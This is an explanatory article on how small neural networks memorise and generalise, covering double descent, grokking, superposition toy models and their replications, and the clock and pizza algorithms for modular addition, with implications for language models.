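# How Small Neural Networks Memorise and Generalise, and What This Explains About Language Models

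## What do memorising and generalising mean, and why study small networks?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps to bring the function's outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples, called the training data. A network memorises when it fits the training examples one by one, in a way that does not help with new ones. It generalises when it also gets new examples right. Language models, which are large networks that predict the next piece of a text, do both. They can recite a well-known poem word for word and answer questions that nobody has written down before.

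In a model with billions of parameters, it is hard to tell whether a given answer comes from memorising or generalising. Researchers have therefore trained toy models, which are networks so small, trained on tasks so simple, that a person can work out almost everything that happens inside them. Researchers disagree about whether the findings carry over to language models.

### A table with gaps

On a clock face with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, adding 3 and 4 gives 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 5, which means adding two numbers, dividing by 5 and keeping the remainder. The whole task is a table of 25 sums. Suppose a network trains on 21 of them and never sees the four marked with question marks.

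| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The 21 visible sums are the training data, and the four hidden ones are the held-out data, or test data. A network that has only memorised the training data will get about one in five of the hidden sums right by chance. The generalisation gap is a network's error on the held-out data minus its error on the training data. A network overfits when it fits the training data closely but does badly on new examples.

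If someone picked the gaps at random, the test is in-distribution, meaning that the test examples come from the same source, in the same way, as the training examples. The classical theory of learning depends on this, and Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call it a crucial assumption in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If someone hides the whole bottom row instead, the test is out-of-distribution, because the network was never trained on examples with 4 as the first number. A network that scores well on scattered gaps may still score badly on a missing row.

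For each sum, the network produces five raw scores, called logits, one per possible answer. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, giving answer *i* with logit *z*ᵢ the probability exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). Training lowers a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, averaged over the training examples. This loss can keep falling after every training answer is right, because scaling up all the logits moves the probability of the right answer closer to 1. Increasing the parameters' size is an easy way to increase the logits. Weight decay is a penalty that counteracts this by shrinking every parameter a little at each step. The usual measure of the parameters' overall size is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

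A model's capacity is the amount of arbitrary information it can store, measured in bits. If someone filled the 21 visible cells with random numbers from 0 to 4, there would be no rule to find, and a network could fit them only by storing about 49 bits (21 × log₂5). Statistical learning theory uses the word in a related sense, to mean how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels.

### Networks that can fit anything

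On the classical view, a model with enough capacity to fit any labels should overfit. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They replaced every label with a random one and trained ordinary image networks, and the random labels did not slow training by much. One network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, about the 10% expected from guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again reached 100% accuracy in training but classified 85.75% of the test images correctly.

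Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain roughly 166,000 bits of information, so the network could store at least about a tenth of a bit per parameter. That was enough to memorise the whole training set, but training on the true labels still found a solution that worked on new photographs. Very many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and only some of them generalise. Knowing that the network can fit the data therefore doesn't tell us which of these settings training will find, or why.

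One suspect was regularisation, the family of techniques that includes weight decay and is meant to keep a model simple. Zhang and colleagues switched the techniques on and off. Weight decay alone raised the test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%; random cropping of the images together with weight decay brought it to 89.05%. So regularisation helps, but most of the generalisation was there without it. (Weight decay was not always so inert. Another of their networks, AlexNet, failed to fit the random labels once it was on.)

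Another candidate is the training procedure. For linear models that start from zero, gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method, provably ends at the solution with the smallest norm among those that fit the data exactly. Perhaps something similar happens in deep networks, and small-norm solutions generalise better. Zhang and colleagues were wary of this explanation too. When they preprocessed images of handwritten digits before fitting them exactly, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error fell by half, from 1.2% to 0.6%. A smaller norm therefore does not always mean better generalisation. Norm could still matter within one encoding of the images, because this comparison was between two different encodings.

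Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the puzzle still open ten years later. Classical theorems connect a small generalisation gap to the simplicity of the whole class of models that training could return. Newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the single model that training does return, but the three philosophers know of no theorem connecting that kind of simplicity to generalisation. They add that the classical guarantees cover the worst case over all possible data, so a very flexible class may still do well on the particular data it is given. If so, part of the answer has to come from studying particular solutions on particular data, and networks small enough to analyse in detail are useful for this.

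### Double descent and grokking

Toy models have mainly been used to explain two surprising patterns in the errors of networks. One is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. The first fall and the rise are expected, because a model that is too small cannot capture the pattern in the data and a larger one overfits. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found the second fall in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. The error peaks at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit the training data exactly. In one experiment, they trained a simple two-layer model on 10,000 images of digits. The model had no predictive ability with 10,000 adjustable features, but with many more, its test error dropped below the lowest value from before the peak.

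In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same fall, rise and fall over the course of training a network of fixed size. They also found translation models that did worse with 4.5 times as much training data, because the extra sentences moved the threshold up to the size of the model. Their intuition is that at the threshold effectively only one solution fits, and forcing it through a few wrong labels ruins its overall shape. Far beyond the threshold, many solutions fit, and training can find one that absorbs the wrong labels with little damage elsewhere. The effect was strongest where they had added wrong labels on purpose. Their 2019 blog post of the same name illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passes through every training point and still stays close to the true curve.

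None of this is unique to deep networks. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) points out that linear models also show double descent, and that researchers first reported the effect about three decades before it got that name.

The other pattern is grokking, generalisation that appears long after the network fits its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on tables like the one above, but larger. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no hint that 49 comes after 48 and had to learn how the symbols relate from the equations alone. The network was a transformer, the design behind current language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters (not counting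 those that encode the symbols). It trained on 4,656 equations, a random half of the table.

Within 1,000 training steps, the network got almost all of the training equations right. It showed very little sign of generalising to the held-out half until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of those equations right. An observer who stopped at step 50,000 would reasonably have concluded that the network had memorised the training equations and would not generalise.

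The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a related task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near the smallest workable training sets (25–30% of the table), removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the training and held-out curves rose more or less together. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed on the permutation task, compared with most other changes they tried. The million-step run used no weight decay, because they wanted to show how late generalisation can begin. The network failed to generalise on some tables. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, it never did so within the allotted time, even with 95% of the entries to train on.

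Researchers disagree about why the delay happens and why it ends. Grokking appeals to them because a single network first memorises and then, after a long stretch of further training, generalises, so they can examine the same network before, during and after the change.

### What a mechanistic explanation adds

An error curve may not show whether a network has learned to add. In the small table above, each of the four missing sums is visible in reverse order: 1 + 2 is missing, but 2 + 1 is there. A network could memorise the 21 visible sums, ignore the order of the two numbers, and score 100% on the held-out data without being able to add. By the definition used here, that network generalises, and its error curve could be identical to that of a network that adds. The curves would differ only if someone hid both 1 + 2 and 2 + 1.

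A mechanistic explanation identifies which quantities a network computes, where it computes them, and how they lead to the answer. It therefore predicts how the network will behave on untested inputs and what will happen if a given part is damaged, so it can be wrong in many more ways than a description of a curve can.

The quantities in question are features: properties of the input that the network represents, usually as directions in its activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. One might expect a layer with 100 numbers to have room for at most 100 features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that it can hold more. Their toy model squeezes a list of feature values *x* into a shorter list *h* = *Wx* and then tries to recover the original as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features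 and a list of length two, the model keeps the two most important features and drops the rest, as long as all five are usually active. When each is rarely active, it represents more than two, along directions that overlap slightly. This is superposition. The price is interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others, and the ReLU together with a negative *b* filters most of it out. (Whole training examples can sit in superposition in the same way, which is one account of what overfitting looks like inside a small network.)

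A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation, such as the trigonometry some small networks use to do modular addition. In a transformer, researchers can start looking for circuits by splitting a logit into the direct contributions of the components. This works because every component adds its output to a running total, which a final linear step turns into logits, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. To find out whether the network depends on a component, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove it or replace its output with something uninformative, and measure how the answers change. If the answers don't change, either the network didn't need the component on those inputs or another part made up for the loss.

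### From a toy model to a language model

Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The same caution applies to any explanation drawn from a toy network. Researchers can test such an explanation on a large model in three ways, which support different conclusions.

The most direct test is to look for the same mechanism inside the large model. If the features and the circuit are there, and ablating them disrupts the behaviour, then the model uses that mechanism, at least on the inputs tested. This does not show how training produced the mechanism, or how much of the model's overall behaviour depends on similar ones. Failing to find the mechanism is limited evidence, because superposition makes features hard to isolate, and a search that starts from the toy model's circuit may miss a different way of computing the same answer.

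One can instead compare the course of training, checking whether the large model's held-out performance also lags far behind its training performance and then catches up. This gives evidence about how a solution arises, which we cannot see in a finished model. But similar training curves are only weak evidence that the mechanism is the same. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no layers, and the delay there is not caused by one circuit displacing another. The choice of measure also matters. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that the jump often looks striking in a plot of accuracy but much less so in a plot of loss. The absence of a delay is equally inconclusive, because the networks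 of Power and colleagues generalised without one when they had enough data.

The remaining way is to derive a prediction from the toy explanation and test it on the larger system. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) did this for grokking in *Omnigrok*. They traced the delay in generalising to a mismatch in how training and test loss depend on the parameter norm. Training loss is low at any norm above some value, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with too large a norm should therefore fit its training data early and generalise late. Using this explanation, they induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the algorithmic tasks where it normally occurs.

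A success of this kind shows that the proposed cause can produce the effect outside the toy setting, but not that it does so in ordinary training. Jeffares and van der Schaar object that grokking on such data required greatly inflated starting parameters, which practitioners do not use. A success also cannot favour one explanation over a rival that implies the same result, so the most useful predictions are those on which the rivals differ. Jeffares and van der Schaar still think toy explanations should go in this direction. They see little sign of double descent or grokking in the training of practical models, and conclude that an explanation of grokking is useful mainly for what it implies about networks that do not grok.

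## What does overfitting look like inside a small network?

A network could memorise by building a lookup table, in which each neuron (one of the numbers in a layer) responds to a single training example and triggers the right output. It would then need a thousand neurons to reproduce a thousand passages. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a network could use fewer neurons by representing the passages as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Memorised examples would be ideal for this because the model reproduces only one passage at a time, so the directions can overlap without interfering with each other.

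Henighan and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied overfitting in the toy model that Elhage and colleagues had used to demonstrate superposition. The earlier experiments had an unlimited supply of examples, so the network could not overfit. Henighan's team used a limited training set.

### The experiment

As before, the network compresses an input *x* into *h* = *Wx* and rebuilds it as *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). The loss is the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, summed over features and averaged over inputs. Each input has 10,000 features. Each feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a typical input has about ten nonzero features. Henighan and colleagues then scaled every input to length 1.

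In the main experiment, *h* has only two numbers, so every example can be drawn as a point on a flat page. Two numbers cannot preserve the values of 10,000 features, so most of the input is lost. The researchers wanted to know which part remains and how this changes with the number of training examples, *T*. They trained each network for 50,000 steps, using the whole training set at every step and a weight decay of 0.01. They had to tune these settings carefully before the pattern appeared.

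### Polygons and pentagons

We can draw a trained network of this kind with an arrow for each feature, which is the matching column of *W*, or with an arrow for each training example, which is its hidden vector *h*ᵢ = *WX*ᵢ.

When *T* is small, the feature arrows show no clear pattern, but the training examples form a regular polygon with *T* corners. The network has given each example its own direction. The feature arrows look random because each one only reflects which examples happen to contain that feature.

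A short calculation shows why a polygon works. If no two training examples share an active feature, they are orthogonal (at right angles to each other). We can then choose *W* so that the output for example *j*, before the bias and the ReLU, is a weighted sum of all the training examples, where example *i* has weight *h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ. On a circle of radius *r*, that weight is *r*² times the cosine of the angle between the two examples. It is largest for example *j* itself and next largest for its two neighbours on the polygon, which have weight *r*² cos(2π/*T*). A negative bias can subtract the neighbours' weight from every example, and the ReLU then removes everything at or below zero, leaving only example *j*. If *r*²(1 − cos(2π/*T*)) = 1, the network reproduces the example perfectly.

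With unlimited numerical precision, two hidden numbers are therefore enough to memorise any number of orthogonal examples of equal length. But adding examples puts neighbours closer together on the circle, so the network needs a larger circle to separate them. Five examples need a radius of about 1.2, and a hundred need about 22.5. In the experiments, the arrows did grow at first, but they were longest at around 30 examples and shrank rapidly in the middle range of dataset sizes.

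With many training examples, five features now form a regular pentagon, and the network largely ignores the other 9,995. (According to *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), regular polygons with five to eight corners are critical points of this toy model's loss, meaning that tiny changes to the parameters barely change the loss.) The examples also trace out a pentagon, but only because almost every example contains at most one of the five features. An example's position now depends on a feature it shares with many other examples, including ones the network wasn't trained on.

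### Measuring how much room an example gets

To follow the change between these two extremes, Henighan and colleagues calculated how much of the hidden space belongs to each example. They called this the example's dimensionality:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*h*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*ĥ*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ)²

Here *ĥ*ᵢ is *h*ᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all examples, including *i*. An example that shares its direction with no other has a dimensionality of 1. The value falls as the other examples point more along the same line, in either direction.

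For five points on a regular pentagon, all the vectors have the same length *r*, so the numerator is *r*² and each term in the sum is *r*² times the squared cosine of an angle.

| Angle from the first point | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Squared cosine** | 1 | 0.095 | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.095 | 2.5 |

The dimensionality is therefore 1/2.5, or 2/5, which means the five examples share two dimensions equally. For a regular polygon with *T* corners the value is 2/*T*, and the trained networks matched this value closely when the training set was small. The same formula works for features, with the columns of *W* in place of the hidden vectors. In the large-data networks, five features had high values and the rest had low ones. Those five values were noticeably below 2/5, probably because thousands of nearly ignored features each add a little to the sum.

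### The bump in test loss

At dataset sizes between the two extremes, neither drawing is tidy, and the test loss is higher than at either extreme. This is double descent as the amount of data varies. The peak in test loss remained when Henighan and colleagues averaged over four random training sets at each size. It also appeared in networks with more than two hidden dimensions. For some combinations of data and width, a larger network or a larger training set made the test loss worse. With four hidden dimensions, longer training made the peak bigger, and raising the weight decay to 1.0 removed it.

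Henighan and colleagues point out that this happened without any wrong labels, since the target is the input itself. They think compressing the input through *h* has the same effect as label noise, because it makes some error unavoidable. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that double descent begins in language models when the information in the data exceeds the model's capacity.

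The bump is small. Every example has length 1, so a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1. The peak in the original experiment was about 1.01, or 1% worse than outputting zeros. The general solution's features help with new examples, but only slightly, since perfectly representing five of 10,000 equally common features lowers the loss by 0.0005. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about how the representation changes than about how well the network performs.

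The number five is also specific to this setup. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the same kind of toy model represents some or all of the features, depending on the hidden layer's width and the properties of the data.

### Replications

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the two-dimensional experiment, and Henighan and colleagues published his results alongside their own. He found the same polygons, the same pentagon and the same untidy stretch in between, but the transitions came at different dataset sizes. His networks left the polygon regime at about 100 examples, compared with about 700 in the original, and began to learn general features at 20,000 instead of 5,000. Between those two points, his test loss reached 5,000, while the original peaked at about 1.01. Neither he nor the original team could find the cause, although the team suspected a difference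 in some training setting.

The factor of several thousand is large and unexplained. It is less alarming because a network that has stretched its polygon very far can produce enormous outputs for an unfamiliar input, and Jermyn's biases grew about three times as large as the original ones. Still, the height of the peak is clearly not a reliable result.

Marius Hobbhahn changed the setup to 1,000 features, each zero with probability 0.99. He again found double descent and very similar arrangements of points. Double descent also appeared when he used other loss functions or added a ReLU between the layers. In his *More findings on maximal data dimension*, the transition comes ten times earlier than in the original, which is a useful clue to what controls it.

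### When the general features appear

Jermyn tested two explanations that the original team had suggested. One was that the network switches to general features when it can no longer fit more examples into superposition, for instance because weight decay limits how far it can stretch the polygon. Stronger weight decay should then make the network switch at a smaller number of examples, but when Jermyn varied the weight decay, the switching point didn't change.

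The other explanation is that a network can learn a feature only after it has appeared several times alongside different features. If so, the switch should depend on how many times each feature appears in the training set, which is *T* multiplied by the probability that the feature is active. Jermyn varied that probability widely, and the networks learned general features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times. In the original setup this takes about 10,000 examples, which is between the figures of 5,000 and 20,000 for the two versions of the experiment. This explanation also fits Hobbhahn's result, since his features were ten times as common.

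Jermyn thought this was only part of the explanation. The curves lined up less well when the network had more hidden dimensions, and he could not explain why the features' dimensionality declined as the training sets grew beyond the switch.

He also repeated some of the training examples. With 30,000 training examples, the network normally learned its five general features. When one example appeared five times, it replaced one of those features at a corner of the pentagon. With more than five repeated examples, five of them replaced all the general features.

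Jermyn roughly estimates how many repeats this takes by comparing two savings in loss. In a dataset of *T* examples and *N* features, each active with probability *p*, learning one feature recovers one value in each of the *Tp* examples that contain it. Memorising an example that appears *R* times recovers its *Np* active features *R* times. Memorising therefore saves more when *R* exceeds *T*/*N*, whatever the value of *p*. With 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, the threshold is three repeats. The estimate ignores constant factors. In his experiments, the threshold was close to 0.4 *T*/*N* for larger datasets and above *T*/*N* for smaller ones.

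A network can therefore memorise some examples and use general features for the rest, and the two compete for the same space. Something similar may happen in language models. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports double descent in these models when a modest fraction of the training text is repeated. The repetition particularly damages their ability to copy text, which depends on a general mechanism. The outcome is similar to that in small networks, but the memorised text may not have displaced particular features.

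### The untidy middle

The middle range worried the Anthropic team because the networks there seemed to represent neither examples nor features. In a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan reported that much of this came from poor optimisation. Two hidden dimensions leave little room for points to move past one another during training, so the networks had got stuck. When the team tried a variety of learning rates (the size of the training steps), memorising solutions had the lowest training loss they found for datasets of up to about 500,000 examples. Beyond that, the general solution has the lower training loss, so the best solution changes abruptly where the two losses cross.

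The original networks learned general features from about 10,000 examples, so for a wide range of dataset sizes they generalised even though a memorising solution would have fitted the training data better. At 500,000 examples, each feature has appeared about 500 times. Jermyn's figure of ten appearances therefore describes when this training procedure finds the general features, not when they become the best way to fit the data. Poor optimisation may also have contributed to the bump in test loss, although the bump also appeared with four hidden dimensions, where Henighan and colleagues had much less trouble with training.

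The note also reports that the memorising solution changes as the training set grows. Any two examples have about a 1% chance of sharing an active feature, so overlaps are rare in a small training set. In a set of 1,000, however, an average example overlaps with about ten others, and exact memorisation becomes impossible. The network then increasingly stores clusters of examples that share features. The researchers still count this as memorising, but a direction that represents a group of examples with something in common is already partway to being a feature. They asked readers to treat the note like remarks at a lab meeting, so its exact numbers deserve some caution.

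Later work on image generators found comparable patterns. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes predicting whether such a model will memorise by comparing the training losses of a memorising solution and a generalising one. This comparison could mislead, because the toy model's training missed the solution with the lower loss over a large range. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), a model that generates handwritten digits passes through a stage in which some of its images closely resemble one another but match no training image. Such images were most frequent at slightly under 21,379 training images. They may be a counterpart to the toy model's clusters, although the toy model does not generate anything.

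### Does memorising mean treating examples as features?

Henighan and colleagues used the polygons to propose what they called a naive theory, which is that a network overfits when it uses features that each stand for a single training example, instead of features that many examples share. The two regimes and the repeated examples fit this theory well. It also explains why a network that has memorised can look incomprehensible to someone searching it for ordinary features.

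The setup was very favourable to memorisation, however. The researchers used so many rare features to make the examples nearly orthogonal, and they scaled the examples to equal length to make memorising easier. Two passages of English share a great deal of vocabulary and grammar, so they are far from orthogonal. The toy features are also all equally common, whereas *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) treats unequal frequencies as one of two properties that a useful toy model of representations must have. The task matters too, because a network that has to rebuild its input must store the whole example, while a classifier can memorise an example by storing enough to recognise it and its label.

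When the examples barely overlap, the training data fit one feature per example as well as they fit 10,000 features that combine at random, so the data alone can't determine which description is correct. We call the first solution memorising because we know the researchers made the data from 10,000 features.

Henighan and colleagues expected their theory to be "overly simplistic" and said that the most obvious open question was whether it applies to real models at all. Olah made a first attempt on a network with 512 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. He modified the dimensionality formula so that it picks, for each example, the direction *v* in which that example stands out most:

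*D*\*ᵢ = maximum over *v* of (*v* · *h*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*v* · *h*ⱼ)²

Most digits had similar values, but a few had values almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be strangely drawn. Olah was tempted to think the network had memorised them as special cases, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

Hobbhahn's follow-up weakens that reading. In the toy model, *D*\* tracked the switch from examples to features. On the digits, the curve of values hardly changed between the random starting weights and the end of training, and the ranking of the examples stayed much the same, even though a network with random weights has not memorised anything. This is likely because *D*\* measures how unusual an example's activations are, and an odd drawing produces unusual activations in almost any network. Hobbhahn still became more convinced that the measure is meaningful, though he had no good explanation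 for the digits result.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*. They studied a two-layer network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones, the basic task of diffusion models, which are the usual kind of image generator. They proved that if the network has at least as many hidden neurons as training images, and the images are different enough from each other, the loss has a local minimum at which each neuron in use holds a scaled copy of one training image. If there are far more images than neurons and the images fall into distinct clusters, the loss has a local minimum at which the neurons hold the main directions of variation within each cluster. Training reached these solutions in experiments, though the proofs do not show that it must. The weights contained the faces themselves after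 training on five photographs of faces, and general patterns after training on 10,000. When some images were duplicated, the network stored those and generalised on the rest, much as Jermyn's networks did with repeated examples.

They then looked for signs of this in large image generators. When Stable Diffusion reproduced a training image, a few of its activations were very large, whereas for new images they were more even. This difference alone separated 500 memorised images from 500 new ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.987, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result supports the idea that a memorised example gets its own representation, even in a large model. It doesn't support the part about superposition, because in the proof each memorised image has its own neuron, which is the lookup table that Henighan and colleagues had considered too wasteful.

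The switch from examples to features also occurs in the Hopfield network, a much older design. It stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies by settling into the nearest stable state. In *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (2023), Negri and colleagues built the patterns from shared features. When the patterns were correlated strongly enough, the features themselves became stable states, although the network had never received them separately. In *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024), the network also gained stable states for new combinations of the features.

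Other small networks behave differently. In the linear generative model of *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026), outputs perfectly resemble the training example when there is only one, but their resemblance to the closest example fades after only a handful, however many dimensions the data have. The polygon depends on a ReLU to filter out interference, and a linear model has no ReLU.

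Memorising does not always leave such a readable trace either. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025), a post on a personal blog, describes a small network that learned a table of random bits, where there is nothing to generalise. The network got the whole table right, but the solution was spread across all its neurons, with no simple match between neurons and entries. It stored about two bits per parameter, while the best method the blogger could construct by hand stored only 1.58, so he could not say exactly how the trained network stored the table.

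## What does a network compute once it has generalised?

Modular addition has a rule, unlike a table of random bits. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known account of how a small network follows it. The network was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, trained to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon fitted these, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the other sums right. It could not have done this just by memorising the training sums and ignoring the order of the two numbers, because only about three in ten of the other sums appear in the training data in reverse.

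### Adding numbers as angles

The network's solution resembles the way people add hours on a clock. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, each number has an angle. Adding two numbers modulo 113 is then the same as adding their angles, because a full turn leads back to the start. A network has no built-in way to handle angles, but it can represent an angle by its cosine and sine.

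The numbers can also go around the circle in different orders. With frequency *k*, each step from one number to the next moves *k* places around the circle instead of one, so the number *a* has the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. Nanda and colleagues found that the network works as follows.

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a list of activations, represents *a* and *b* by cos(*w*ₖ*a*), sin(*w*ₖ*a*), cos(*w*ₖ*b*) and sin(*w*ₖ*b*), for a few values of *k*.
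2. The attention and neuron layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(*w*ₖ(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*)cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*)sin(*w*ₖ*b*) and sin(*w*ₖ(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*w*ₖ*a*)cos(*w*ₖ*b*) + cos(*w*ₖ*a*)sin(*w*ₖ*b*).
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*ₖ(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which equals cos(*w*ₖ(*a*+*b*))cos(*w*ₖ*c*) + sin(*w*ₖ(*a*+*b*))sin(*w*ₖ*c*). The values cos(*w*ₖ*c*) and sin(*w*ₖ*c*) are fixed for each answer, so they can be stored in the weights.
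4. The logit for *c* is a weighted sum of these cosines over the different frequencies.

The cosine of zero is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. The right answer makes *a* + *b* − *c* a multiple of 113, so it gets the highest score at every frequency.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 has an angle of about 154° and 5 has an angle of about 257°. Together they make 411°, which is one full turn plus 51°, the angle of the number 1. The network would get the cosine of this angle from the first identity: (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62. The scores for all seven answers are then:

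| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequency 1** | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| **Frequency 2** | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| **Frequency 3** | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| **Sum** | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer already scores highest, but the nearest wrong answers score 0.62. Each frequency puts the numbers around the circle in a different order, so different wrong answers score close to the right one. Adding the three rows therefore reinforces only the right answer, and every wrong answer totals −0.5.

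This matters much more with 113 numbers on the circle. At any single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so the network would have to multiply its scores by several thousand to be confident in the right one. That takes large weights, which weight decay penalises. Nanda and colleagues' network used five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If we give these equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, which is a comfortable margin.

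### Evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence. They first looked for repeating patterns in the weights and activations using a Fourier transform, which splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies. Random weights would contain all 56 frequencies in similar amounts. The trained embedding contained only six in substantial amounts, and later parts of the network made significant use of only the five listed above.

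They then checked whether these waves combine in the way the identities require. The map from the neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with an error of less than 0.55% of the map's size. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of *w*ₖ(*a*+*b*) explains between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million logits that the network produces over all possible sums.

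Individual neurons were also specialised. For 433 of the 512, a formula using products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 affected the logits almost only at that frequency.

These patterns could still be a by-product of something else, so the researchers also removed or replaced parts of the computation and measured the loss. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss a lot, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Blocking the ten directions instead raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the loss from guessing uniformly among 113 answers (about 4.7). Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

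The simplified copy probably beats the original because the discarded parts were mostly noise, perhaps including remnants of memorising. The original loss was already about 0.00000024, so a 70% improvement makes no practical difference to the answers. The ablations show convincingly that the network depends on these five frequencies. They give less evidence about how it produces the cosine of *a* + *b* from the separate cosines of *a* and *b*, and most of the later disagreement is about that step.

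### The clock and the pizza

To follow the identities literally, a network has to multiply. A layer of ReLU neurons cannot do this directly, but attention can, because it multiplies the information it moves between input positions by a weight that also depends on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined what happens without this multiplication. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, including an ordinary one-layer transformer and one whose attention weights were constant, so that attention could only add the two embeddings together.

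Both networks learned to add and placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary transformer used the algorithm described above, which they named the clock, and that the other network used a different one, which they named the pizza.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. By the usual formulas for sums of cosines and sines, this midpoint is

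cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)).

The part in the second bracket is a direction that depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the region closest to that line looks like two opposite slices of pizza. The first factor can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the other side of the centre, so the network needs a way to treat both ends of the line alike. Absolute values do this, and ReLU neurons can easily compute them. Since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, they also double the angle, which turns half the sum back into the whole sum. The resulting score is

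|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)),

the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

That factor is the weakness of the pizza algorithm. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the midpoints of nearly opposite pairs are so close to the centre that the network can barely distinguish their sums. Using several frequencies helps here too, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

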